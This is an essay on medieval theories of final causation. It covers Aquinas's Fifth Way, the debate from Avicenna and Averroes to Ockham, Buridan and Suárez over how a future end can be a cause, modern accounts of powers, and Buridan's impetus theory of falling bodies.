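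A stone dropped from a roof hits the pavement much harder than one dropped from knee height, although both are equally near the centre when they land. If nearness to the end determined a stone's speed, the two should land at the same speed. Aquinas could reply that a stronger inclination makes a stone gain speed more quickly, and that the stone from the roof has had longer to gain it. But then he would have to say how much speed an inclination of a given strength adds in a given time. He offers no way of measuring either the inclination or the speed. Aristotle elsewhere compares speeds by the ratio of the weights, but even if his ratios were right, we could use them only to compare two falls, not to work out how long either takes.

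## How can a thing without a mind aim at anything?

Aquinas argues in two steps that a stone's inclination depends on God's knowledge. He first tries to show that everything that acts does so for an end. He then argues that a thing that cannot know its end needs something else to direct it there. Some recent philosophers accept a version of the first claim but see no need for the second.

### Why every agent needs an end

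The first step comes in *Man’s Ultimate End*, a part of the *Summa Theologiae* about the purpose of human life. Aquinas asks there whether only rational beings act for ends. By an "agent" he means anything that brings about a change, so fire is an agent when it heats a pan. His argument runs:

1. Matter takes on a new form only when an agent moves it, because nothing brings itself from potentiality to actuality.
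2. An agent with no tendency toward any particular effect would not do one thing rather than another.
3. So an agent that produces a definite effect must have a tendency toward that effect.
4. Whatever an agent has such a tendency toward is its end.
5. So every agent acts for an end.

The Latin word for this tendency is *intentio*, which here doesn't imply that the agent has anything in mind.

In his commentary on the *Physics*, Aquinas defends the second premise by saying that whatever is open to several outcomes is to that extent only potential, and that nothing acts insofar as it is only potential. Socrates's desire determines whether he sits down, and a natural inclination must likewise determine what fire does.

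A critic will probably object to the fourth premise. Something must explain why fire heats a pan and never cools it, but the fire's own heat seems to be enough. If "end" means only the definite effect that an agent's form disposes it to produce, then every regular effect is an end by definition, even if it does nobody any good. Aquinas therefore still needs his separate argument that agents tend only toward what is good for them, and the stone was already a problem for that argument.

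Aquinas distinguishes two ways of tending toward an end. A man moves himself toward an end because he understands what an end is and can arrange the means to it, while an arrow reaches its target because an archer sent it. In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says the target is the end of the arrow's motion as well as the archer's end, although only the archer knows it. He thinks everything that lacks reason tends toward its end as the arrow does, including animals, even though they perceive what they are after. He compares the whole of non-rational nature to an instrument that God uses. A person can also be directed this way, since a man who carries out someone else's order need not know what it is for.

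### The Fifth Way

Near the beginning of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas offers five short arguments for the existence of God, known as the Five Ways. The fifth starts from ends in nature:

1. Natural bodies that lack knowledge act always or nearly always in the same way, so as to obtain what is best.
2. This does not happen by chance, so they tend toward an end.
3. A thing that lacks knowledge tends toward an end only if something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
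4. So there is an intelligent being that directs all natural things to their ends, and we call this being God.

Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, explains that by "best" Aquinas means only what is best for a thing of that kind in its circumstances. Human beings are not the fastest animals and don't have the keenest noses, but their limbs and senses are good enough to keep them alive. Weigel also thinks the argument covers all natural bodies, including stones, because its conclusion does.

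The conclusion goes further than the premises in at least one respect, because every natural thing could have a director without all of them having the same one. Weigel finds the missing step elsewhere in Aquinas, who argues that things with contrary natures would not form a single order unless one governor brought them together.

Owens (2020), in *Aquinas' Fifth Way*, notices that the argument makes a similar jump, from things that lack awareness (*cognitio*) to a director that has intelligence. A chimpanzee can use a stick, so an animal with awareness but no intellect may direct a thing without awareness to an end. The jump is smaller if by "things without awareness" Aquinas means things that lack intelligence, which would include animals. His commentary on the *Physics* supports this reading, because it uses the swallow's nest and the spider's web as examples.

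In *The Governance of Things in General*, a later part of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that chance events are evidence of a governor. A chance event falls outside what the things involved were tending toward, so if nothing tended toward anything, there could be no chance events. He adds that things would have no tendencies without a governor, especially if they lack knowledge. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts the third premise of the Fifth Way, because Aquinas relies on much the same premise here.

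### An inner source and an outer director

Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that a natural thing, such as an acorn, has its source of change inside it. But he also holds that anything without knowledge needs direction from outside, and it is hard to see how both claims can be true of the acorn.

Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, thinks that Aquinas reconciles the two principles by placing the first inside the second. God directs the acorn by giving it an inner source of growth, and the acorn then grows by its own nature. Barnes calls the ends within nature "horizontal". The mature oak is one such end, and we can use it to explain the acorn's growth without mentioning God. The "vertical" question is why things with such natures exist at all and what the whole order is for, and Aquinas's answer is God's goodness. Aquinas's commentary on the *Physics* is almost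 entirely about the horizontal kind. Barnes finds only one mention of providence in it, a brief remark that if nature acts for an end, an intelligence must order it.

Owens uses Modestine, the donkey that carried Robert Louis Stevenson's bedding through France, to illustrate the difference between this kind of direction and ordinary interference. Stevenson imposed the carrying on her, but eating and drinking belong to being a donkey, and Aquinas holds God responsible for her having a donkey's ends. On this view, the drive of a tree's roots to grow toward water is itself God's direction of them, rather than the result of God pushing them.

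Aquinas explains this further when he discusses Aristotle's image of the art of shipbuilding inside the wood. He agrees with Aristotle that an agent can have an end without deliberating, and says that nature seems to differ from art only in being an inner source of change. But he then describes nature as the plan of a divine art, which God has put into things and by which they move to a definite end. In the same way, he says, wood would build itself into a ship if a shipbuilder could put his art into it.

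For Aquinas, somebody has to put the art in the wood. Pasnau (2020), in *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, regards this as a deep break with Aristotle, who seems to have used the image of art in the wood to show that nature needs no guidance from outside. Aristotle says that art does not deliberate, and on Pasnau's reading Aquinas takes this to mean that the artist has already finished deliberating. Aquinas therefore holds that the ends of mindless things come from an intelligence outside them.

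Pasnau attributes the change partly to piety and partly to the way medieval philosophers increasingly took the efficient cause as their model for all causes. If an end has to be a cause in that sense, it is natural to think of it as a particular thing somebody has in mind, like the ship a builder is working on.

Others have seen the same shift. Michael Ruse, in Bernáth and Kodaj's collection *Teleology* (2023), thinks Aquinas, as a Christian, had to return to a designer like Plato's. Owens admits that the Fifth Way makes natural things look more like artefacts than Aristotle would want, and notes that one commentator called confusing the two an Aristotelian "mortal sin".

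Barnes and Pasnau disagree less than it may appear, because Pasnau is describing where the acorn's end comes from and Barnes is describing where it is. Aquinas's God gives the acorn its end by making it an acorn, so the distinction between intrinsic and imposed ends doesn't settle the matter. A doorstop loses its end once nobody wants the door open, but we can't test the acorn the same way by taking God away, because Aquinas holds that without God it would cease to exist. An Aristotelian who did not believe in a creator could agree with Aquinas about everything that happens as an acorn grows into an oak and still deny that anyone had planned it.

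### How good is the comparison with an arrow?

Owens and Weigel both warn that the example of an arrow flying toward a target can mislead, because the arrow's motion is forced, while a stone's fall is supposed to be natural. The archer could as easily have shot the arrow the other way.

In *The Governance of Things in General*, Aquinas considers the objection that a thing whose nature already determines it to one outcome needs no governor. He replies that this necessity comes from God, as the necessity in an arrow's flight comes from the archer. He grants that a person who imposes a motion on a thing does violence to its nature, whereas God gives a creature its nature. But he thinks we can infer God from a stone's natural motion just as well as we can infer an archer from an arrow's forced motion.

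The inference is weaker, however. We look for an archer because arrows do not fly at targets if left to themselves. If we found arrows on the floor beneath a broken shelf, we would not look for someone who had aimed them there, since arrows fall on their own. A thing that acts by its own nature also does so when left to itself, so we lack the reason we had to look for an archer. The comparison helps to explain what Aquinas means by an end that the thing itself does not know, but it gives little support to the claim that every such end requires a mind.

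Owens offers a better argument for that claim. He says that a goal, unlike a mere outcome, must be in place before the action starts. If someone promises a great shot but will only tell us afterwards what he was aiming at, he had no goal. A pianist is performing a piece, not doodling, only if the piece already exists on paper or in the pianist's head. Likewise, if Modestine's natural activities have a goal, one of her possible futures must count in advance as success for a donkey. Owens thinks only a mind can single out a future in this way, and no mind on earth does it for plants and spiders.

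Aristotle could reply that the form of a donkey already exists in Modestine's parents, and in Modestine herself from the start, so it can serve as a standard without anyone thinking about it. On his view, she grows toward what her parents already are. Aquinas could ask why that form should count as a standard for her and not merely as a description of how donkeys usually turn out. The choice between them depends on whether a form can set a standard by itself, as Aristotle's reply requires, or whether standards need a mind to set them, as Aquinas holds.

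### Does regular behaviour need a director?

The most common objection to the Fifth Way is that things may behave regularly without anyone directing them. Weigel's modern version is that everything that happens may result from physical laws and the arrangement of matter, with no need to mention ends. Owens gives the examples of a regular orbit, which gravity can explain, and the patterned cloud that rises from a volcano, which nobody thinks the volcano was aiming to produce. William of Ockham already held in the fourteenth century that reason alone gives us no good grounds for believing in ends in mindless nature.

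Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, reply that the Fifth Way starts from regular behaviour that also has good results. Weigel quotes an example about heat from *On Truth*. Heat by its nature breaks things down. This is useful only if it happens in a certain way and stops at a certain point, and nothing in heat determines when it stops. Aquinas concludes that if there were only materials and efficient causes, all the usefulness in nature would be due to chance. McInerny, in *A First Glance at St. Thomas Aquinas*, presents Aristotle as facing the same choice between chance and ends.

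Natural selection provides a third possibility, at least for living things. Animals whose bodies regulated heat badly left fewer offspring, so most of the animals we see regulate it well. A Thomist can rightly point out that selection itself depends on molecules bonding and parents reproducing in regular ways, but it is much harder to say what good a molecule gets from bonding. The Fifth Way's best evidence of good results therefore comes from plants and animals, where there is now a rival explanation. Selection doesn't explain how simpler things behave, but it is doubtful that the results of their behaviour are good for anything.

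McInerny also concedes that God's causality could hardly serve as a specific explanation. On his view, God made grass green, but God also made every other feature of the universe what it is. He thinks Aristotle brought in a prime mover to account for nature as a whole. If so, botanists who accept the Fifth Way and botanists who reject it have to find out why grass is green by the same methods.

### Powers that point beyond themselves

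Several recent philosophers have argued that things can be directed at outcomes without having a mind or being directed by one. They begin with powers, also called dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. A wine glass that stays in a cupboard for a century is fragile the whole time. Its fragility is a power to break, so we can't say what the power is without mentioning breaking, even if the glass never breaks.

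Many philosophers had thought that only minds could be directed at something that might not exist. Franz Brentano, an Austrian philosopher, made this the mark of the mental in 1874, and his successors call it intentionality. A child, for instance, can be afraid of a wolf that isn't there. In *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional* (1996), Ullin Place argued that it is instead the mark of powers, such as fragility. George Molnar called the directedness of powers "physical intentionality" in *Powers* (2003), and held that a power's identity depends on the manifestation it is directed at, which for fragility is breaking. Powers can also be as unspecific as thoughts. A wine glass is disposed to break, but not into any particular set of pieces, just as a thirsty man may want a drink without wanting any particular glass of water.

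If Place and Molnar are right, Aquinas was correct that fire must have a tendency toward something definite. But the tendency would be part of the fire's power itself, so fire would need no archer to direct it. A Thomist may still ask why things with such powers exist, which is Barnes's vertical question again.

In *Finality Revived* (2017), Oderberg takes the comparison further, arguing that Place and Molnar had rediscovered final causes without quite realising it. A power is directed at a kind of outcome rather than at any particular instance of it. Minds are directed this way too, but they do it by forming general concepts, which a glass doesn't form. Oderberg therefore treats thought and physical powers as two kinds of finality, or directedness at an end.

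Stephen Mumford, in *Intentionality and the Physical* (1999), objects that physical intentionality comes too close to attributing something like a mind to all matter. He thinks we can keep what was attractive about it by saying, more simply, that we identify such properties by what they do. When we call a glass fragile, for example, we pick out a property that makes it break when hit. Alexander Bird believes that the fundamental physical properties are powers, but he also rejects the comparison with thought in *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007). He argues that the supposed marks of intentionality either don't fit powers or fit them only in a weak sense.

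It seems strange to say that a glass aims at breaking. A glass that survives for a century hasn't failed, as an archer has when he misses. A dog whose way to its food is blocked will try another, but a glass never tries another way to break. The glass also has powers to melt, to hold wine and to ring when tapped, and the theory of powers gives us no way to determine which of these, if any, the glass is for.

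Defenders of powers can reply that even this weak directedness is more than a fact about what would happen. David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will make it tough as soon as anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is fragile until he casts the spell, so its fragility cannot simply be the fact that it would break if struck. Lewis himself thought that a more careful statement about what would happen could deal with such cases. On his account, the glass is fragile because it has some structure that would make it break if it were struck and kept that structure for long enough afterwards. If he is right, we can describe the glass completely without saying that it is directed at anything.

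Oderberg replies that finality does not require a mind, which is why he prefers the word to "intentionality". He can also accept that a glass never tries or fails, since on his account trying is only one form of finality. But breaking does the glass no good, so it cannot be an end in Aristotle's sense. The growth of a tree's roots toward water is a better candidate, because the roots can fail to reach water, and the tree is worse off when that happens.

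## How can an end that does not yet exist be a cause?

A woman sets out across town to meet a friend. An Aristotelian would say the meeting is the final cause of her walk. But the meeting hasn't happened when she sets out, and it never will if the friend has fallen ill, so it is odd to call it a cause of steps she has already taken.

The difficulty troubled medieval philosophers for centuries. Robert Pasnau, who follows the debate in an essay in Perler's collection *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality* (2001), finds a clear statement of it in John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan theologian. Scotus considers it as an objection to his own view. With its steps spelled out, it is a dilemma:

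1. When an agent acts, the end either exists or does not.
2. If it exists, there is nothing left to achieve, so it is not an end.
3. If it does not exist, it cannot cause anything, because a non-being causes nothing.
4. So an end is never a cause.

Aquinas answers a similar objection, that a cause comes before its effect but an end comes last. Spinoza revived this objection in the seventeenth century.

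The dilemma is less serious for Aristotle. On the usual modern reading, an acorn's end is the state toward which its form tends, and that form is already in the acorn, so nothing in the future has to act on the acorn. Pasnau thinks the problem became pressing because medieval philosophers took a cause to be a particular thing or state that directly helps to produce a particular effect. To say that rain falls for the sake of the corn, they had to explain how a crop that had not yet grown could influence the weather.

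Most medieval philosophers wanted the end itself to be a cause, and they looked for a way to say so. An easier answer, which may seem too obvious to argue about, is that the thought of the meeting causes the walk and the meeting itself causes nothing.

### The friend and the bath

The answer that later scholastics cited most often comes from Avicenna (c. 980–1037). In his *Metaphysics* (VI.5), he distinguishes the end as it exists in reality from the end as it exists in the soul. The meeting in the woman's mind causes her walk, and the walk brings about the actual meeting with her friend, so the end causes its own coming into existence. The end in her mind is also the "cause of the causes", because it makes all the other causes act as causes.

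Pasnau argues that this is different from the easy way out, though it sounds similar. Avicenna holds that the forms of things are present in the soul, so one form can exist both in the mind and in the world. He can therefore say that the meeting itself, as it exists in the woman's mind, moves her. The historian Anneliese Maier read him as saying only that a representation of the goal is the final cause. On her reading, Avicenna has replaced ends with mental states. Pasnau's reading preserves ends, but only for readers who accept that what is in the woman's mind has the same form as the meeting and doesn't merely stand for it.

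Aquinas replies that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention. Many readers took this to be a shorter statement of Avicenna's view. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) disagreed. He read Aquinas as holding that the real end moves us, and that our knowing about it is only a condition of its doing so.

Averroes (1126–1198) assigns the causal roles differently. In his example, a man thinks of the public bath, wants to go, and walks there. Averroes says that the bath has one form in the soul and another outside it. The form in the soul is an efficient cause, because it produces the man's desire and his walk. The bath outside is the end, and it produces nothing. This seems right about what the man wants, because he wants to wash, and he can do that only in the bath outside.

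Averroes explains that the man moves toward entering the bath, which is still in the future when he sets out. The example makes the problem look easier than it is because the building already exists. If the end is something outside the soul, it may not exist yet, and the dilemma returns.

Averroes doesn't mention Avicenna in this passage, though Latin readers treated the two as rivals. Pasnau regards their disagreement as mainly verbal. Both think that the man wants the real bath and gets there by thinking about it, so they differ only over whether to call the real bath or the bath in his mind the final cause. But anyone who chooses the real bath has to allow that something can be a cause without existing.

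### The rose in the mind

Scotus accepted the common answer and tried to explain how a thing can be in a mind at all. The sun is present to a rock by shining on it, but Scotus thought that a rose is present in another way to someone thinking about it. He called this "objective being". A thing has it by being the object of somebody's thought, so the term meant roughly the opposite of what it would mean today.

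A patient's future health can then avoid both sides of the dilemma. It doesn't yet exist in the world, so the doctor still has something to achieve, but it has objective being in the doctor's thoughts, so it is not simply nothing. Scotus even calls objective being a real existence.

He needs this last claim, because otherwise the health in the doctor's thoughts could no more cause anything than a health that doesn't exist. But the claim is hard to accept. When a child thinks about a dragon, we would normally say that there is a thought and no dragon, rather than that the dragon exists in a special way.

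### Ockham's walk for health

William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347), another Franciscan, at first held a view much like Scotus's. He said that a castle exists as something conceived in the builder's mind before it exists in any other way. He later rejected such conceived objects and mocked the "little world" they were supposed to form. He now held that an act of thinking directly represents things outside the mind, which left no castle in the mind to serve as a final cause.

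Pasnau suggests that this change helped turn Ockham away from Avicenna, but Ockham gives a simpler reason. A man who takes walks for his health loves the health he would have outside the soul, and he walks for the sake of that. He does not love health as it exists in his soul, because he already has that, however ill he is. The final cause must therefore be real health, as Averroes had said about the bath.

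Pasnau warns that the fullest version of this argument survives only in the notes of an unsympathetic and not very competent student. But Ockham clearly held the position, because he also says in his *Quodlibetal Questions* that an end causes by being desired in its own reality, which need not exist when the effect comes about.

Ockham rejects the remaining premise, that what does not exist is not the cause of anything. He says we can conclude that something is not a cause only if it doesn't exist and nobody loves or desires it. He compares love with thought. It would be a fallacy to argue that Homer exists because he exists in someone's thought, and in the same way, a man can love his future health although it does not exist yet. If we can think about what does not exist, Ockham sees no reason why it should not also motivate us.

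An efficient cause produces something, and matter is what something is made of, but he admits that what a final cause does is less certain. He answers that an end moves an agent only in the sense that the agent loves the end and acts for its sake. Nothing passes from the end to the agent, so the movement is only metaphorical. Aristotle had also said that an end such as health is active only metaphorically.

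This may no longer be causation. Ockham says elsewhere that when a true cause is present, its effect occurs, and when the cause is absent, the effect does not. The man's future health fails this test, because he takes the same walk whether or not he ever recovers. His love of health comes much closer to passing. Pasnau notes that it is not at all clear how Ockham thought an end could pass.

### Buridan's churchgoer

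John Buridan (c. 1300–1361), who taught in Paris, was not persuaded. In his *Questions on the Physics* (II.7) he asks whether an end is a cause, and he begins with what everybody says. If you ask an old woman why she is going to church, she will say it is to hear mass, and if she is going to market, she may say it is to buy a tunic. Buridan thinks a kind of natural impulse leads people to talk this way, and that we should not dismiss what everyone accepts. But he can't see how anything that exists could depend on something that doesn't.

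Buridan therefore separates two things that people call ends. When a man builds a house for himself, the house is an end in the sense that his work is meant to produce it, and the man is an end in the sense that he does the work for his own sake. Buridan accepts the man as a final cause, since the man exists before the work begins, but not the house, because it is an effect of the building. Ockham had similarly concluded that when someone drinks a bitter medicine, the drinker, rather than his health, is properly the final cause.

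The mass is like the house, since the woman's walk allows her to hear it. Strictly speaking, Buridan says, she should answer that she is going to church because she wants or intends to hear mass. Her wanting exists before she leaves home, so it can explain why she leaves. Earlier philosophers had avoided this easy solution.

In II.13 he argues for it with the example of a doctor who wants to heal Socrates. The doctor's intention does not depend on Socrates' future health, because that health does not exist yet and, if Socrates is incurable, never will. The doctor has the same intention and gives the same treatment whether or not Socrates can be cured.

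This is a good reply to Ockham. Buridan can accept that we love, fear and think about things that do not exist, but he denies that our actions depend on those things. He assumes that an effect must somehow depend on its cause, and Ockham's own test for a true cause is much the same.

Aristotle might have said that Socrates is potentially healthy and that treatment makes this potential actual. Erik Åkerlund, in Bernáth and Kodaj's collection, explains why Buridan could not say this. For Buridan, to be something only potentially is not to be it at all, and what does not exist cannot cause anything, so an unrealised potential cannot help to explain why anything happens.

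Åkerlund also notices a problem for the final causes that Buridan keeps. A doctor may set out to help a patient who, unknown to the doctor, does not exist. This patient is no more real than a future cure. If the doctor's belief in the patient is enough to explain the journey, it is tempting to say that such a belief is also enough when the patient is real. The person for whose sake someone acts would then not be a final cause either, at least when that person is another human being.

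Historians disagree about how much of the final cause Buridan meant to keep. Åkerlund thinks he accepts a narrow kind of final causation that belongs to rational agents. In *Buridan's Radical View of Final Causality and Its Influence* (2023), Lagerlund warns that Buridan's continued talk of ends can mislead us into thinking he still found some use for final causes in nature. He points out that Albert of Saxony, Paul of Venice and Luis Coronel (d. 1531), later philosophers who studied Buridan closely, all understood him to have rejected final causality. *John Buridan on Final Causality* (2024) likewise finds that he does not try to defend the end of an action as properly a cause of it. There is little dispute about nature, since Åkerlund also concludes that Buridan could not use final causes to explain what happens there.

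### Health in general

Pasnau thinks Buridan wins the argument with Ockham, but only because both treat the end as something particular, such as the health that Socrates will have next week. If the doctor's end is instead health in general, the incurable patient is no longer a counterexample. To intend to make Socrates healthy, a doctor must grasp what health is and find it attractive, and he can do both whether or not Socrates recovers.

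The suggestion also helps with ends that are not about anyone in particular. Someone may look for a cure in order to save lives without having heard of Socrates. Buridan knew that we have such general intentions, and he thought it absurd that an intention about human beings should depend on people in Rome or on people who are not yet born. If the intention depends only on a general idea of human beings, this absurdity does not arise. Avicenna may have had something like this in mind, because he says that the definition of a human being does not presuppose existence in the world or in a soul.

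The difficulty is that we then have to say what health in general is. If it is something besides healthy people and their doctors' thoughts, we have added an abstract object to the world to explain why a doctor visits a patient. Ockham was a nominalist, who held that only individual things exist, so he could not have accepted such an object. Pasnau himself doubts that the explanation justifies adding one.

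Health in general also cannot explain why the doctor visits Socrates one day and stays in bed another, because it is the same on both days. The doctor's intentions can explain this, and Buridan said we should mention them instead.

A defender of ends could give up the claim that they are causes and say only that they help explain what happens. Pasnau thinks Buridan has an answer to this too, at least for things without free will. Buridan holds that whatever such things do follows necessarily from what already exists. The earlier conditions then explain it fully, and mentioning the end is at best a useful shortcut.

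### Fire, rain and a swallow's nest

If an end can be a cause only by being known, something without a mind can have a final cause only if some mind knows the end. Aquinas was glad to accept this because it let him argue from natural things to God. Ockham also believed that God has a plan for nature, but he asked what we could say about ends by reason alone.

In *Quodlibet* IV.1 he replies that someone who strictly followed reason would not ask for what purpose a fire comes about. The question "has a place only in voluntary actions", in Pasnau's translation. To explain why fire heats wood rather than cooling it, we need only say that this is its nature.

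Ockham's reason is that we have evidence of ends only where an agent could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Buridan's old woman could have gone to market this morning instead of to church, and we can explain this by supposing that she would then have had a different end. But given the same conditions, fire always burns dry straw, so there is no variation to explain by giving it one end rather than another.

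This reverses Aristotle's argument from regularity. Ockham holds that Aristotle's arguments are sound only for an agent that can go wrong while everything else stays the same, so on his view regular behaviour makes an end unnecessary. Ockham can also answer Aquinas's claim that an agent with no tendency toward an end would not do one thing rather than another. He can agree that fire has a definite tendency and say that its nature is enough to provide one.

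Ockham's argument depends on a strong view of free will, which is a weakness. If the woman's choice followed from her character and circumstances as strictly as burning follows from fire and straw, by Ockham's standard we would have no evidence that she goes to church for the sake of the mass. Most people who believe that human choices have such causes also believe that humans act for ends. They will therefore reject his standard and need a different reason for denying that fire acts for an end.

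Ockham allows that animals have ends, because their appetites change. In this he goes further than Aquinas, who had compared animals to an archer's arrow. Ockham thinks that any ends mindless things have are hidden from us. He says this even about rain, which is surprising, since watering crops seems an obvious end. Pasnau's explanation is that Ockham is thinking of a single shower. Even if God sends it for a purpose, we can't work out that purpose from the circumstances.

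Ockham recognises that Aristotle sometimes uses "end" more loosely, for whatever regularly follows if nothing interferes, as if someone had foreseen or wanted it. A fire has an end in this sense even if no mind directs it. But Ockham considers this use improper.

Marilyn McCord Adams, a leading Ockham scholar, questioned in 1998 whether he had a consistent view. In *Quodlibet* II.2 he says nobody can prove that every end for which natural causes act is known or directed by anyone. This seems to mean that natural causes might act for an end with no mind involved. He then answers the question of why fire heats, although in IV.1 he says there is no such question to ask about natural actions.

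Pasnau replies that Ockham, as a theologian, can mention ends that he believes in by faith and still deny that philosophers can prove them. He adds that the Latin words for "why" can be used to ask for a final cause or for a cause of any kind, and that fire's nature answers only the wider question. The second point removes the apparent conflict about fire. The first is less certain, because Ockham doesn't say in the sentence at issue that he is speaking from faith. But he could be using "for the sake of" in Aristotle's looser sense, which doesn't require a mind, and then the two passages would agree.

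Buridan applies the same approach to the swallow's nest, which Aristotle had used as evidence for final causes. He agrees that the swallow doesn't think about its young, and says it knows no more about the chicks to come than a tree in blossom knows about its fruit. But he concludes that the chicks cannot be what makes it build, because they depend on the nest and not the other way round. He attributes the swallow's mating and nesting to its own form and nature, the influence of the heavenly bodies at certain seasons, and God.

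Buridan allows us to say that swallows build nests for their young, but he treats this as a convenient way of speaking rather than a true explanation. The chicks are easier to mention because everyone can see them, whereas we don't know in detail how the swallow's nature or the season has its effect.

But the nest suits the chicks so well that we can fairly ask why swallows have a nature that leads them to build it. Buridan can answer that God in his wisdom gave them this nature. Without that answer, his causes would explain each step in building the nest but leave its usefulness a coincidence, which is what Aristotle had accused his opponents of doing. Pasnau observes that a biologist's answer would not provide a final cause in the medieval sense either. If giraffes have long necks because long-necked giraffes have fed well, then the past and present success of such necks explains them without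 any appeal to future feeding.

### Suárez and the pull of the Grail

Two and a half centuries after Buridan, Suárez made the most elaborate attempt to keep the end as a cause. In *Francisco Suárez on Causation*, Schmid (2022) explains that Suárez wanted a single definition to cover all four of Aristotle's causes. In the *Metaphysical Disputations* (1597), he defines a cause as a principle that of itself "inflows" being into something else. Bronze and shape do this by constituting a statue, and a sculptor does it by producing one, but Suárez calls the influence of an end "very obscure". He therefore starts, in Disputation 23, with human choices, which we know best, and later extends his account to the rest of nature.

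He holds that an end, unlike every other kind of cause, does not have to exist in order to act. Somebody only has to know or conceive of it, and it can even be impossible. For example, a knight may spend his life searching for the Holy Grail even if there is no Grail, provided he believes in it and thinks it would be good to find.

Suárez says that such an end attracts the will, and he uses the traditional name "metaphorical motion" for this attraction. When the knight decides to look for the Grail, there is only one act of will, which comes from both his will and the Grail. The attraction is not a separate event before that act. The act is a case of efficient causation insofar as his will produces it, and of final causation insofar as the Grail draws it out of him. The journey that follows is only an indirect effect of the Grail, because it results from the decision.

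The attraction also differs from the guidance of a plan. A builder who has decided to build a house works from a mental model of it. Suárez counts the model as an efficient cause, since it directs the work, and reserves final causation for the appeal of the house itself.

Some readers have concluded that a merely metaphorical motion leaves the end with no real causal role. Sydney Penner, whose defence of Suárez appears in Hamid (2021), *Efficient Cause as Paradigm?*, points to a passage where Suárez rejects this. Suárez says he calls the motion metaphorical because it is neither physical nor a kind of production, "not because it is not real". *Suárez on the Influx or Causality of the Final Cause* (2025) goes further and argues that the end's causality is a component of the action, which happens at the same time as the efficient causality.

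If that is right, Suárez can say that something real is present when the knight decides, even though the Grail is not. This answers the objection about order, because nothing has to work backwards from the future, but it is less successful against the objection about existence. Buridan would ask why we should trace the attraction to an absent Grail rather than to the knight's idea of it. Suárez could reply, as Ockham did, that the knight wants the Grail and not an idea. That is true, but it doesn't explain what makes him set out.

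Suárez needs a further step to explain mindless things such as fire, which have no will for an end to attract. He holds that nothing in nature can act unless God acts with it, and he calls this God's concurrence. When fire burns straw, God also acts in the burning and intends its end. That end is therefore a final cause of what the fire does, although the fire has no knowledge of it.

But God does not change, so no end can draw God into making a decision, even metaphorically. Suárez replies that God does everything out of an eternal love of his own goodness, and that this is enough for final causation. Schmid has argued that this reply is inconsistent with Suárez's general definition of a cause, while Penner has defended it. The reply is at least awkward for Suárez, because he had explained the influence of ends by their attraction, and there is no such attraction in God's mind, the only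 mind through which the ends of mindless things are supposed to work.

### Had the efficient cause become the model?

Pasnau believes that the scholastics had come to model every cause on the efficient cause, which may be why ends gave them so much trouble. He thinks that this also left them vulnerable to the mechanical philosophers of the seventeenth century. If all four causes are supposed to work as a builder or a fire does, it is natural to conclude that we need only efficient causes. Pasnau doesn't accuse the scholastics of simply confusing final and efficient causes, which they took great care to distinguish.

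Schmid finds the same tendency in Suárez. In Schmid's reading, when Suárez describes every cause as giving being to an effect of its own, he is applying a description of the efficient cause to the others. Suárez says that the definition suits efficient causes "most properly". Schmid limits this claim to how Suárez understood causes, since Suárez repeatedly says that the final cause comes first in reality.

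Hamid disputes even the weaker claim. Suárez says that the definition suits efficient causes most properly, but in the same paragraph he says that it also truly and properly suits the end. Penner had already argued that the context counts against giving the efficient cause priority. Suárez also accepted an older definition, that a cause is something on which something else of itself depends, and he thought the two definitions equivalent. The older definition does not favour the efficient cause, since a statue depends on its bronze as much as on its sculptor.

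Hamid then looks at how university teachers read Suárez in the first half of the seventeenth century. The French monk Eustache de Saint-Paul knew that some people used "cause" only for efficient causes, but rejected that usage. Christoph Scheibler, a Lutheran professor at Giessen, put the efficient cause first only in the order of inquiry, because we have to see what a thing does before we can learn its form or its end. The view that only efficient causes are real did circulate, but Hamid traces it to renewed interest in the Roman Stoic Seneca, whom Suárez and Scheibler both argued against.

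These readers provide good evidence that Suárez did not openly demote the other causes. Their evidence is weaker on assumptions that he and they may have shared without noticing, and it is too late to show what Ockham and Buridan assumed. The dilemma about non-existent ends only partly supports Pasnau. The requirement that a cause exist does not come from efficient causes in particular, since bronze that doesn't exist can't be the matter of a statue. The requirement that a cause come before its effect is easier to trace to efficient causes, since a builder exists before the house, while the form of the house begins to exist only when the house does.

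Hamid places the real break with Johann Clauberg (1622–1665), a German professor who tried to combine scholastic metaphysics with Descartes's philosophy. In a work of 1664, Clauberg defined a cause as a principle that gives being to something different from itself. Matter and form no longer qualified, because he regarded them as parts of a thing. He held that, strictly, only an efficient cause produces anything, and that people use causal language loosely when they speak of ends as moving the will. Hamid thinks Clauberg took this position because he had adopted Descartes's view of what exists, in which bodies and minds are complete things in themselves and are not made up of matter and form.

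## Why did the new physics of motion need no inclinations?

Buridan thought that a swallow's future chicks play no part in making it build a nest. He also changed the explanation of how stones move, but there he was trying to repair Aristotle's physics, not remove ends from it. Over the next three centuries, others gradually replaced the rest of the old account. By 1687 a physicist could calculate how a stone falls without asking what it tends toward.

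### Buridan's impetus

Aristotle's physics had trouble explaining why a stone thrown upwards keeps rising. The motion is forced, so something has to keep pushing the stone after the thrower lets go. Aristotle thought the air did this by rushing round from the front of the stone to the back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Buridan and his younger colleague Nicole Oresme (c. 1320–1382) objected that it is easier to throw a stone than a bean, although moving air should have more effect on the bean. They also asked which way the air goes when two stones fly past each other in opposite directions.

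Buridan answered that the thrower gives the stone an impetus, a power of motion that stays in it after it leaves the hand. The encyclopedia article *Buridan, Jean* explains that Franciscus de Marchia, who taught in Paris around 1322, had already proposed something similar but thought that the power soon faded by itself. Buridan thought that impetus would last forever if the stone's weight and the resistance of the air did not wear it down. He thought it depended on a body's quantity of matter and its speed, so a stone can take on more of it than a bean.

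He used the same idea to explain why falling stones speed up. At first only its weight moves the stone, so it moves slowly. But the motion gives it impetus, which acts together with the weight. The stone moves faster, gains more impetus, and so on until it reaches the ground. A stone dropped from a roof lands harder than one dropped from knee height because it has had longer to build up impetus. Its speed therefore depends on how far it has fallen and not, as Aquinas thought, on how near it is to its goal.

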